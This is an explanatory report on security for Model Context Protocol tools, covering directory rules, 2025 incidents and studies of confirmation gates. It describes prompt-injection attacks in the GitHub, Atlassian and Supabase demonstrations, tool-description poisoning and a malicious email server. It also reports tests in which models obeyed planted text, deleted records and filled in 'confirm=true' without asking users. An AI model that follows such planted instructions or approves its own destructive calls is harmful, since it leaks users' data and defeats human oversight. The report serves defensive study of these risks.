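A vendor can publish tools without anyone's approval, but it needs approval to list them in a directory, a catalogue of reviewed tools that users can connect to an AI company's assistant. Anthropic runs a directory for Claude, and OpenAI runs one for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

Anthropic's checklist for vendors prohibits any tool that accepts both web requests that only fetch data and requests that change it, even if the tool's description explains the difference. Vendors must provide at least one tool for reading and another for writing, and Anthropic suggests separate tools for creating, updating and deleting. GitHub's merged review tool would meet the requirement because all its actions are writes, but it doesn't use separate tools as Anthropic suggests.

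The split matters because each tool has one set of labels, which a host can use to decide when to ask the user for approval. No label would be accurate for a tool that could both fetch and delete invoices. However, the rule refers to types of web request and does not mention query languages such as SQL, in which the same kind of request can read a table or delete it. Anthropic accepts tools that take free-form queries as long as the description identifies the interface they call.

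Anthropic and OpenAI both require vendors to label their tools. Anthropic requires a title and a label that marks the tool as read-only or destructive. In its answers to vendors' questions, it attributes 30% of rejections to missing labels. OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation, as of August 2026, requires vendors to set three labels and justify each one in writing. Two match Anthropic's, and the third, `openWorldHint`, marks tools that interact with outside systems or publish something.

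OpenAI also requires vendors to treat any tool that sends data out as a write, even if it changes nothing in the vendor's own system. This is a good rule, because sending data out is the last step in the lethal trifecta. Billwright, for example, could not label `send_reminder` read-only just because it leaves the invoice unchanged.

Both companies ban some financial functions rather than relying on labels alone. Anthropic's directory policy bars software that transfers money, cryptocurrency or other financial assets, or that carries out financial transactions for users, "unless otherwise expressly permitted by us in writing". Anthropic says it may revisit the restriction. OpenAI bars money transfers, cryptocurrency transfers and investment trades.

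OpenAI allows vendors to sell only physical goods through their plugins, and it bans many of those, including weapons, tobacco and prescription drugs. A vendor cannot sell subscriptions, digital content or credits through its plugin, or link to a page where the user could upgrade. Customers can still use features they have already paid for. Users normally complete a purchase on the seller's website. Instant Checkout, which lets people pay inside ChatGPT, is a trial open only to selected marketplaces.

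OpenAI forbids plugins from collecting or processing payment-card data, protected health information, government identity numbers, or credentials such as passwords and API keys. Anthropic's policy has no such list, though it requires vendors to handle sensitive data responsibly.

The table applies these rules to some of Billwright's functions and to the purchase of a larger Billwright plan. It follows the rules' plain wording, and a reviewer might decide differently.

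| Function | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory |
|---|---|---|
| `send_reminder` | Allowed with labels | Allowed with labels |
| `delete_all_invoices` | Allowed with labels | Allowed with labels and a safeguard such as confirmation |
| `change_payout_account` | No specific ban | No specific ban |
| `create_api_key` | No specific ban | Barred, because it handles a credential |
| `issue_refund` | Barred without written permission | Probably barred as a money transfer |
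| Buy a larger plan | Barred without written permission | Barred as a digital service |

### Should directories ban payments outright?

Anthropic gives no reason for its ban. OpenAI places transfers and trades on a list of "fraudulent, deceptive, or high-risk services", which suggests it is worried about fraud. That worry is reasonable, because many attackers want money and the user may not get it back. Since attackers can keep trying, a payment tool that behaves well in ordinary use can still be unsafe.

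A ban is also easy to apply, which matters because the review can be light. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as a "Community" connector. It may then select the most useful ones for "Verified" status, for which people test every tool. An automatic scan can probably detect that a tool moves money, but it would be much worse at checking whether the vendor has set sensible limits on the amounts and recipients.

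Research on automatic scanning supports this caution. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for risky functions, such as running commands or writing files. It flagged 367 of 491 samples in a collection of attacks based on 45 real servers. The researchers also tested it on nine servers that other developers had made vulnerable on purpose. By reading the code, the scanner flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers. When it ran the servers in an isolated environment, it flagged all nine, but gave five with quite different flaws the same risk score. The paper reports no false-alarm rate. A scanner like this can detect that a function exists, but is not yet much use for deciding whether the function is safe enough to list.

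The main argument against the bans is that they are based on the type of function, not on how much harm it can do. Both directories appear to bar a $20 refund to the client who originally paid, but neither specifically bars `change_payout_account`, which could send all of the studio's future income to a thief. Both allow `delete_all_invoices` if it has the right labels and, at OpenAI, some safeguard. Building careful spending limits into a refund tool makes no difference under the published rules.

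Bans may also push people towards unreviewed tools. Subscribers to Claude's paid plans can connect servers outside the directory, and developers can download any of the 1,578 payment servers that Stein counted. Those figures do not show that the bans caused the growth in payment servers, and many of the servers' developers may never have wanted a listing. But there is clearly demand for payment tools, and the directories are in a better position than most users to set conditions for them.

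Exceptions make the rules less even-handed. Anthropic can permit a payment tool in writing, and OpenAI chooses which marketplaces can use Instant Checkout, but neither company's rules include criteria for qualifying. A large payment company can probably negotiate, while a small one like Billwright may not get a reply. OpenAI's ban on digital sales looks more like a commercial decision than a safety measure, since a $10 subscription puts the buyer at less risk than a $2,000 sofa.

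Barring payments by default is reasonable as long as most listings get only an automatic scan, but the companies should publish the conditions for an exception and extend the ban to functions that change where money goes without moving it. For now, Billwright could probably satisfy both directories by letting the agent prepare a refund and having the bookkeeper approve it on Billwright's website, much as OpenAI already requires for purchases.

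## What did the first security incidents show?

Vendors added some of these restrictions after a series of security problems emerged in 2025. The problems had three main causes. Some servers had ordinary software bugs. Others worked as designed but put too much authority in one set of tools, for example by letting an agent both read private files and publish text. Some attacks also relied on untrusted content containing a prompt injection.

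Each cause needs a different remedy. Vendors can fix bugs in their own code, and they can reduce an agent's authority by removing tools or narrowing its credentials. They cannot stop a model from following planted text, but they can limit how much of it reaches the model. In two further cases, someone had built the attack into the server's own code.

In the table, "demonstration" means that researchers showed an attack or flaw without reporting any real victims.

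| Case | Cause | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Asana, project-management software (May–June 2025) | Software bug | About 1,000 customers, with no known misuse |
| Reference server for PostgreSQL databases (August 2025) | Software bug | Demonstration |
| GitHub (May 2025) | Too much authority and untrusted content | Demonstration |
| Atlassian, support-desk software (June 2025) | Too much authority and untrusted content | Demonstration |
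| Supabase (July 2025) | Too much authority and untrusted content | Demonstration |
| `postmark-mcp`, a fake email server (September 2025) | Hostile code | Real users, number unknown |
| Postman's official server (November 2025) | Hostile code | Real releases, number of users unknown |

### Asana's leak had no attacker

Asana launched its MCP server on May 1, 2025, so that customers could look up and update their tasks through assistants such as ChatGPT. On June 4, it found a bug that could show one organisation's data to MCP users in another. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reports that the bug had apparently been there since the launch, almost five weeks earlier.

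The Asana bug could leak data without an attack, because an employee who asked an assistant an ordinary question could receive another company's tasks in the answer. Each user's access level limited what could appear, but TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* lists project details, discussions and uploaded files among the data at risk. Asana said the bug affected roughly 1,000 customers, less than 1% of its paying customers. There is no sign that anyone exploited the bug or that users noticed the extra data.

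Asana took the server offline and fixed the code, but it did not notify customers until June 16. Until then, its public status page described the outage as "maintenance", according to IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a log of status notices. Asana then offered customers logs of their users' activity, asked them to delete any data that belonged to someone else, and made them reconnect by hand when the server returned on June 17. Deleting the data may have been difficult, since an assistant could already have copied it into a summary or a saved chat.

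Asana has since replaced the server. According to its documentation, developers must register each application in advance, and tokens for the new server do not work with the company's ordinary programming interface. Administrators on its most expensive plans can also block individual AI applications. These changes limit what a thief could do with a stolen token, but they would not prevent another bug that mixes up two organisations. Asana still gives every connection access to every tool, including any it adds later, so an assistant connected today would gain the ability to delete data if Asana added a tool for it.

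Billwright could catch this kind of bug by creating two test companies and checking before each release that no tool returns one company's invoices to the other.

### A read-only server that could write

In November 2024, Anthropic published an example MCP server for PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Anthropic said the server would let agents query a database but not change anything. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) showed that agents could use it to make changes.

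Before running the model's query, the server opened a read-only transaction, a group of commands during which PostgreSQL blocks all changes. But the server accepted several commands in one query, and one of them could end the transaction early. Any later commands ran with the full permissions of the server's database account, and in Datadog's demonstration a single query deleted every table.

The bug was in the server, but a read-only database account would have protected the data from changes, because PostgreSQL checks an account's permissions on every command. Datadog recommends such an account even for servers with no known flaws, and Supabase's current read-only mode uses one. Checks in the server should be only a second layer of protection.

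Permissions do not prevent every problem. Calls from different users could share one database connection, so one user could change a setting that made other users' queries fail. The patched version accepts only one command at a time and closes the connection after each call.

The fix was slow to reach users. A researcher first reported the flaw eight days after the release, and Datadog, which found it independently, sent Anthropic a patch on April 1, 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own version of the server, applied the patch the day it received it. Anthropic corrected its source code on May 29 but archived the project the same day without updating the published packages. In August, developers were still downloading the flawed version about 21,000 times a week. An example server can easily end up in real products, so a vendor that publishes one should maintain it or withdraw the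 packages.

### GitHub's server worked as designed

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) demonstrated an attack on a user with both public and private repositories. The researchers posted a public bug report containing instructions for an agent, then, playing the owner, asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The leak included the fictional owner's salary and plans to move to South America.

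Invariant Labs called this a critical vulnerability in GitHub's server but acknowledged that the server's code had no flaw. The owner's token allowed every call the agent made. Removing either the untrusted content or the agent's excess authority would have stopped the attack. For example, a token limited to the public repository would have given the agent no private data to leak.

Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would block the attack even if the agent's token is broad, but it would also block legitimate work, such as copying a fix from one project to another. A vendor could reasonably make this limit the default and let users turn it off.

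In August 2025, GitHub responded by starting to check tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords, access keys and other secrets. This protects against a serious kind of leak, but it would probably not have caught a salary or a travel plan. In December, GitHub (2025) began removing hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and proposed changes, but an attacker can still write the instructions in visible text.

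Lockdown mode, which GitHub introduced in the same update, is a more direct remedy because it withholds outsiders' text altogether. But most useful bug reports on a public project may come from outsiders. A maintainer who wants an agent to sort through them has to leave the mode off and use a narrow token instead.

The mode, which was meant to protect users, later turned out to have a bug. According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, a server that handled several users checked everyone's permissions with the first user's credentials. It could therefore fail to withhold text from a later user's agent. If the first user's token expired, the checks failed for everybody until someone restarted the server. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644* (2026) rates the severity as medium and lists versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected. As with Asana's bug, the server failed to keep its users separate.

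### Support tickets and Supabase

Support tickets suit this kind of attack because companies invite strangers to write them and employees with broad access read them. Willison (2025), in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, described a June demonstration against Atlassian's server. An outsider submitted a ticket with planted instructions. When an employee asked an AI agent to process the ticket, the agent used the employee's permissions to copy internal data into it, where the outsider could read it.

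In July, the security company General Analysis demonstrated a similar attack with Supabase's server. As Willison recounts, a developer asked the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contained instructions to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the conversation. The agent could do both because it used a database role that is exempt from row-level security, the rules that determine which records each user may see.

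Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. Willison still wanted much clearer warnings, because a read-only agent could read private data and might have another way to send it out.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) stated that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, since the database still enforces those rules. That is technically correct but not very reassuring, because the role used in the demonstration was exempt from the rules.

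Supabase was more candid about its other defences. It had wrapped query results in text warning the model not to follow instructions in the results, and had tested these warnings on weaker models, which are easier to trick. It had also experimented with using a second model to look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it, and Supabase concluded, "Never connect AI agents directly to production data." Production data means the live records of real customers. Developers should give agents a test copy or anonymised data instead.

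This is good advice for developers who have a test copy, but Supabase observed that many people who build software mainly by instructing an AI have only a live database. They are among the most likely to use the server and the least likely to follow the advice. Supabase therefore also planned changes that depend less on the user's care, including access tokens limited to particular tools and data, and a "production mode" that restricts risky actions on live data.

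The absence of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has used these attacks, because the agent acts with valid credentials and a successful theft can look like ordinary work in the vendor's logs. The demonstrations prove that the attacks were possible with 2025 models, but they don't measure how often attackers try them.

### Fake and hijacked servers

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, published the code of its MCP server on GitHub. Someone copied the code and released it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked normally. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the next version to September 17, 2025. That version contained one extra line that sent the attacker a hidden copy of every email.

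Koi, the security company that discovered the change, estimated that the package had exposed 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day from about 300 organisations. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% led to active use, each by a separate organisation. This is little more than a guess, because one organisation can download a package many times. ThaiCERT counted 1,643 downloads in total, barely more than Koi's weekly figure, so few developers can have relied on the package for long. There were probably victims, but nobody has established how many.

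The model could not have prevented the theft, because the tool's name, description and results were all normal. Narrower permissions could not have prevented it either, because an email server needs permission to send email. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

Postmark said that it had no connection with the package and that its own service was secure. It had never published its server on npm, which left the name free for an impostor. A vendor can reduce this risk with little effort by publishing its server under its own name on the registries its customers use and listing the official packages on its website.

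A vendor's official package can also be compromised. In November 2025, OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed three versions of the MCP server from Postman, which makes API testing tools, as malicious. Attackers had compromised the real package as part of Shai-Hulud, a wider attack on npm packages, so customers who carefully chose the official server were exposed too. Many setup instructions increase the risk by having the user's computer fetch the latest version each time the server starts. Naming a fixed version instead would give the vendor time to notice a bad release before it reached everyone.

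A hostile server can also misuse tools from honest vendors, because the model receives all the tool descriptions together. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, Li and Gao (2025) used one tool's description to instruct the model to change the recipient whenever it used another server's email tool. The attack worked in most of their tests with three popular hosts, even though the model never called the hostile tool. Billwright's `send_reminder` would resist this attack because Billwright's own code supplies the address.

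Li and Gao also found that when two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor ran the one from the server listed first, regardless of which one the model chose. Cursor classified this as a functional problem, but the mix-up could send a customer's message through the wrong company. Until hosts handle duplicate names reliably, `billwright_send_reminder` would be a safer name than `send_reminder`.

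The risk grows with the number of connected servers. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) found that attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when the agent was connected only to a server the attacker controlled, and 78.3% when it was connected to four others as well. Blocking all data flows between servers cut the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%, but agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks (61.8%, down from 94.2%). The tested models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. The trade-off probably remains, since many useful tasks involve moving data from one vendor's software to another's.

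### How common are the flaws?

In one of two large studies that went beyond individual incidents, Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six public registries in June and July 2025. They scanned servers from four of the registries for tools that pass the model's inputs to a dangerous operation, such as running a command, and flagged 833. They then read the code of 41 flagged servers and confirmed the finding in 37.

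The 833 vulnerable servers can't be divided by the total of 67,057 to get a vulnerability rate of 1.2%, because the scan covered only some of the servers and programming languages and could not extract the tools from every server it covered. The 833 is also the sum of four registries' totals, so it may count the same server more than once. Li and Gao's own rates range from 1.2% in one registry to 4.4% in another.

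Only 18 servers had suspicious tool descriptions, and most of those were demonstrations of known attacks. In five, developers told the model to call another tool without considering that a different server might have a tool with the same name. On this evidence, careless code was far more common than openly hostile descriptions. But the search used a fixed list of phrases and labels, so it could miss an attack that was worded differently, and it would not have caught `postmark-mcp`.

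In the registries, Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 depended on redirects from renamed accounts, whose old names an attacker could register in the same way. In both cases, the attacker could put a new server behind an established listing. A vendor that renames its account should keep control of the old name and correct its listings. One registry also displayed nine GitHub access tokens that developers had pasted into their setup examples, and five still worked.

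Zha and colleagues examined 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools, using data from April to July 2025. Their system uses a language model to find the code behind each tool and suggest how an attacker could misuse it, then discards suggestions that fail a set of fixed checks. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, and 8,422 of these (31%) required two or more tools from the same server.

In one case, a server had one tool that ran commands but refused dangerous ones, and another that wrote files. Each might have passed a review on its own, but an attacker could use the second to write a forbidden command into a file, then use the first to run the file.

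The researchers tried to reproduce 150 reports from a sample of 100 servers and succeeded with 124. Nineteen of the 20 reports that involved several tools were real, though they came from only nine servers. None of the 19 produced the harmful effect when the researchers ran only the last tool in the sequence. This is good evidence that vendors need to test their tools in combination.

The total of 27,123 is not a count of confirmed flaws, because one server can produce many reports and some describe the same problem. The system also misses some flaws. With some of its checks turned off, it led to 168 confirmed flaws in the sample instead of 124, but also to many more false alarms. Some reports concern tools that run any command they receive, which may be what the developer wanted. These tools have too much authority, and vendors can fix that only by narrowing what the tools can do.

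The two studies also set different standards of proof. Li and Gao counted a flaw if the code showed an unchecked path from an input to a dangerous operation, whereas Zha and colleagues had to make the harmful effect happen. Zha and colleagues tested Semgrep, the general-purpose scanner on which Li and Gao built their system, and could reproduce only 27 of its 141 reports. Li and Gao filtered Semgrep's results further, so this does not disprove their figure of 90%, but many of the 833 servers may be harder to exploit than they appear from the code.

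Both studies describe servers from mid-2025, and developers have since fixed or abandoned some of them. One of Zha and colleagues' confirmed cases involved a widely used server that lets agents operate a web browser. A malicious website could get the agent to upload a private file from the user's computer through the ordinary steps of opening a page, clicking and uploading. The vendor first told the researchers that its security policy did not cover the problem, then fixed it about two weeks later.

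## Does a confirmation step put a person in the loop?

A person who reads a risky call before it runs can stop it, whether it came from a model's mistake or a planted instruction. Software that relies on this review uses a confirmation gate, which holds a call until someone or something approves it. The Model Context Protocol specification says there should "always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, but it doesn't require the host or the server to ask for approval.

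### Two places to ask

The host can ask the bookkeeper to confirm a call before forwarding it. It shows her the tool's name and the inputs the model has written, then waits for her answer. The same kind of prompt can cover every server she has connected, but the host has little information about Billwright's data. It may show her `cancel_invoice` and `INV-2041` but be unable to tell her that the client received this invoice last week.

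Billwright's server does have that information, and it can request confirmation through elicitation. Before acting on the call, the server returns a question, such as whether to cancel a $1,200 invoice that the client has already received. The host shows the question to the bookkeeper and must make clear which server sent it. She can accept, decline or close the window. Model Context Protocol treats closing the window as a separate response because she has made no choice.

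The server can ask for confirmation in two ways. In form mode, the host shows the bookkeeper a few fields and passes her answers back. The server receives the word "accept" from the host and cannot verify that a person chose it. In URL mode, the host asks her permission to open a page on Billwright's own website. Here "accept" means only that she agreed to open the page, so the server must check its own records to see whether she approved the cancellation. It must also check that the person on the page is the one whose agent made the call. URL mode takes more work to build, but it gives Billwright much better evidence that the bookkeeper herself approved.

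Elicitation works only if the host supports it, which the host declares in each request. If it doesn't, the server must either run the tool without confirmation (fail open) or refuse (fail closed). The specification does not set a rule for this choice, and *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang et al., 2026) found that some developers leave confirmation to the host. A server for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines, by default runs calls that its rules mark for confirmation when it cannot ask. A server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default because, according to its documentation, hosts check destructive calls themselves.

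Many hosts don't relay a server's confirmation questions to the user. One database server in MCP's official registry asks the user before it deletes a database, but if the host lacks elicitation, the feature that relays such questions, the server deletes the database without asking. By default, Cline and LibreChat, two popular open-source hosts, neither relay these questions nor prompt the user before a call. A user who connects that server to either host could therefore lose a database without being asked.

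### Four labels and who believes them

A host that prompts for only some calls needs a way to decide which ones. MCP has four risk labels for this, which the vendor sets on each tool.

| Label | What it tells the host | Value if the vendor leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, rather than only add | True |
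| `idempotentHint` | The host can safely repeat the same call | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool reaches people or systems outside its own domain | True |

The defaults are worst-case values, so if Billwright labelled nothing, a host that followed them would treat `list_invoices` as a tool that might destroy data. With accurate labels, the host could let `list_invoices` run freely, treat `create_draft` as a harmless addition, and show a warning before `cancel_invoice`. It could also avoid retrying `send_reminder` after a lost connection, since a retry might send the client a second email.

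A hostile or careless vendor can set the labels too. When developers first discussed them, Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked how a host could use a label it could not trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, argued that hosts should ignore every label from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title. According to Model Context Protocol, the compromise in the specification was that all labels are hints, hosts must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each host decides which servers to trust.

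Hosmer's position is right for labels that make a tool look safe, because the operator of a hostile server gains from lying about those. A host can safely accept a "destructive" label from any server, since a false one only causes an extra prompt. But that label adds little, because the defaults already treat an unlabelled tool as destructive. A cautious host therefore gets new information only from labels that make a tool look safe, which are unreliable when the server is untrusted.

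Most hosts treat the user's decision to install a server as sufficient trust and make no further distinctions. Yao and colleagues examined 41 hosts and found that marking a tool as destructive changed nothing in 39 of them, because the host either prompted regardless of the label or never prompted. The directories require accurate labels, but this therefore protects users only where the host acts on those labels. As of March 2026, no MCP host showed the labels in its approval prompts, so users couldn't use them to judge for themselves either.

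A label also stays the same for every call to a tool, whether the call cancels one invoice or five hundred. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, a group led by engineers from GitHub and OpenAI has been considering since April whether to let labels vary between calls and how labels should relate to human approval. The group can only make recommendations, so vendors should not wait for it to build their own checks.

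### Why `confirm=true` is not approval

Many vendors try to add a confirmation step without depending on the host by giving the tool an extra input, usually called `confirm`. If the model calls `cancel_invoice` without it, the server replies that the action is permanent and that the model should call again with `confirm=true`. The vendor hopes the model will ask the user before calling again.

Nothing makes the model show the bookkeeper the request before confirming it. The model writes all the inputs, including the confirmation, and the server receives the same message whether or not the bookkeeper has seen anything. Some servers return a random code that the next call must include, but the model can copy that too. A `dry_run` setting that the model can switch off has the same weakness, as does bnerd's requirement that the caller repeat the name of whatever it wants to delete.

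A confirmation step often doesn't even make the model pause. In tests by Yao and colleagues, users asked an agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to delete a note, and the server required `confirm=true`. In 135 of 160 runs, the model set it on the first call, before the server had requested it and without checking with the user. This did no harm because the users wanted the note deleted, but the model evidently filled in `confirm` like any other field.

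The extra input can still be useful, because a server that first returns a preview gives the model a chance to detect that it has picked the wrong invoice. Billwright could keep the input for that purpose, as long as it doesn't count the result as the bookkeeper's consent.

### How often does anyone ask?

Yao and colleagues read the source code of servers and hosts to find out whether the two together require a person to approve a destructive call under default settings. They counted a tool as destructive if it can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, and they sorted these tools into five tiers.

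| Tier | What the server does by default | Estimated share of destructive tools |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| T1 | Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| T2 | Applies a check that the model can pass by itself, such as `confirm=true`, at least when the host can't relay a question | 8.9% |
| T3 | Asks the user, but runs anyway if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
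| T4 | Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

About 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation step (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Only about one in 200 requires a person's response before it runs.

The sample came from MCP's official registry, which listed 29,242 GitHub repositories. Of these, 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. The researchers took the 200 with the most stars and 800 others at random. A program found 16,711 tools in the code and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive, based on signs such as a name that begins with "delete". The researchers drew 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models from different companies classified each one independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classified 269 as destructive.

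Two people checked a sample of 60 tools without seeing the models' answers. They chose the same tier as the models for 58. They were less sure what counts as destructive, but agreed with the models on 51 of the 56 tools they felt confident about. In the other five cases, the models had labeled an action destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless, such as renaming a project. At that rate, about 12% of the tools the study counts as destructive would no longer count. The researchers also edited 20 tools so that they knew the correct tier, left four others unchanged, and wrote 30 small servers. The models classified all of them correctly.

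The search program was a bigger weakness. When the researchers listed every tool in 40 of the repositories, they found that the program had missed 83% of the destructive ones. They arrived at 90% by adding the missed tools to their estimate. That figure is fairly stable, since it stays between 87% and 91% when any one of the 40 repositories is left out. The number of tools with a destructive label is much less certain, and the interval for tools with neither a label nor a confirmation runs from 43% to 88%.

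Few servers use elicitation, and most that use it also provide a way around it. The researchers read all 36 repositories in the sample that mentioned the feature and found 168 tools that by default ask the user before a destructive action. If the host can't relay the question, 100 of these tools accept an input that the model can set instead, 30 go ahead without confirmation, and 38 refuse.

### Most hosts don't ask either

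The 41 hosts in the study were popular open-source projects. Twenty-five were applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 were software development kits (SDKs), libraries that developers use to build agents. An AI coding agent traced what each host did with an ordinary tool call in a fresh installation. A second agent repeated this for 20 hosts and got the same result for each.

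Seven hosts, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, prompt the user before ordinary calls. Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses the labels to determine whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a language model. The other 32 have no approval step by default. These include all 16 SDKs, which are not finished products, and 12 of the 16 let a developer add approval with an option or a short piece of code. The applications are a better guide because people can use them as they are, and 16 of the 25 have no approval step by default.

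*An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) looked at many more projects in less detail. The study used a language model to read the code of 1,723 open-source applications and found that 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until the user allows it, whether or not that step is on by default. It also found that 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off in advance. In 20.0%, the application's model could call any connected tool without either control.

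Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host to see how often a person ends up in the loop. For the 25 applications, neither side enforced approval in 60.7% of pairs. The host prompted for approval in 31.9%, and the server requested it through elicitation in 2.0% and through a separate channel, such as its own web page, in 0.9%. The servers' checks make very little difference to the total. Sixteen of the 25 applications (64%) don't enforce approval themselves, and the servers' checks only reduce the share of pairs without enforced approval to 60.7%.

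The study counts pairs rather than calls, though, so it gives an obscure chat program the same weight as VS Code. It also can't show what users have changed in their settings. The results depend heavily on which hosts are included. When the researchers added seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, the unapproved share fell to 47.5%. That is roughly the share we would expect if those seven left almost nothing unchecked, although the researchers had to rely on the products' documentation. With the SDKs included, the share among open-source hosts was 74.9%.

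Billwright's risk depends on which agents its customers use. Customers who use a well-known commercial assistant probably have some check before `cancel_invoice` runs. A customer whose developer built an agent with an SDK may have none, and Billwright can't tell from the calls it receives which kind of agent sent them.

### A live test

The researchers also ran some of the hosts against their own small server, which stored notes. When the user asked to delete a note, the open-source coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted it without asking for confirmation. Codex CLI and Crush, another coding agent, showed an approval dialog first, and cancelling it stopped the call. When Codex CLI ran without a user present, it failed closed, refusing to delete anything because nobody could approve.

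A second test used prompt injection. The user asked the agent to delete one old note, but the list of notes contained planted instructions to delete another, called "tax records 2025". The test covered five inexpensive models, each with 240 runs across the four SDKs. Four of the models deleted the tax records in 479 of their 960 combined runs. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never deleted them.

The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4o mini deleted the records in 215 of its 240 runs and Gemma 4 in only 10, while the totals for the four SDKs were similar. On the server that only labelled its tool as destructive, all 180 attempted deletions succeeded. Requiring `confirm=true` helped somewhat when the planted text did not mention this input, but 127 of 169 attempts still succeeded because the models often supplied it themselves. When the text mentioned it, 172 of 175 succeeded.

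These models are cheap and some are old, so their rates are weak evidence about the best current models. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests that Trajectory Labs ran in July, in which injected instructions succeeded in an average of 0.09% of runs against recent Claude models with no permission check. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03%. Anthropic paid for the evaluation, and the two sets of tests used different attacks. The rates for cheap models still matter to vendors because many of their customers will choose an inexpensive model for routine work.

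### What would close the gap?

Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if hosts or servers changed their defaults. The table gives their results for the 25 applications. "Harmless" tools are those the search program flagged but the models classified as non-destructive.

| Change | Destructive pairs that run unapproved | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless pairs in which the user is asked |
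|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label says the tool is safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool fails closed | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation barely helps, because so few servers have a question to relay. Prompting for every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive helps a great deal. This requires no work from vendors who have labelled nothing, since the host applies the protocol's cautious defaults to their tools. The remaining 5.4% are tools that can do lasting damage but were labelled safe by their developers. That figure covers only the kinds of tool the search program could flag. Including the tools it missed raises the share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts.

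The drawback is that users would see many needless prompts. Out of every 100 pairs with a harmless tool, they would have to answer a prompt in about 83, up from about 33. The burden could be even greater, because these figures leave out plain reading tools that never looked dangerous, which would also trigger a prompt if they had no label. Vendors can reduce these prompts by labeling their tools. If Billwright marks `get_invoice` as read-only and `create_draft` as non-destructive, a host that follows the rule and trusts Billwright can prompt only for cancellations and refunds.

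Making every destructive tool fail closed looks safest in the table because nothing runs unapproved, but 71.0% of pairs would end in a refusal, mostly because the host can't relay the server's confirmation request. Some of these refusals would block actions the user had already approved. For example, the bookkeeper might approve a cancellation in the host's own prompt, but Billwright's server would reject it because it never received her approval. Refusals of this kind account for 14.4% of pairs across all 41 hosts.

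The researchers suggest letting hosts declare that they obtain human approval, so that servers refuse only when no one has been asked to approve the action. A host could declare this falsely, but users of an honest host wouldn't have to approve the same action twice. Until the protocol has such a feature, Billwright's best choice for a high-risk function is to hold the request for the bookkeeper to approve on Billwright's website. This works with any host, including those without elicitation, but it interrupts the bookkeeper, so Billwright should reserve it for the few functions where a mistake would be serious. For the rest, it can offer staged changes and undo.

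### Do people read the prompts?

All of these calculations measure whether someone has to press a button, not whether that person understands what it does. Most of the evidence on understanding comes from software developers, who see the most prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%.

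A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably fine. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits what security researchers call approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention as prompts repeat. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

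The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and people may look harder when their own data is at stake. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing prompts with "auto mode", in which a language model reviews each action. The model blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six commands that the model missed, so using both would still have blocked less than 90%.

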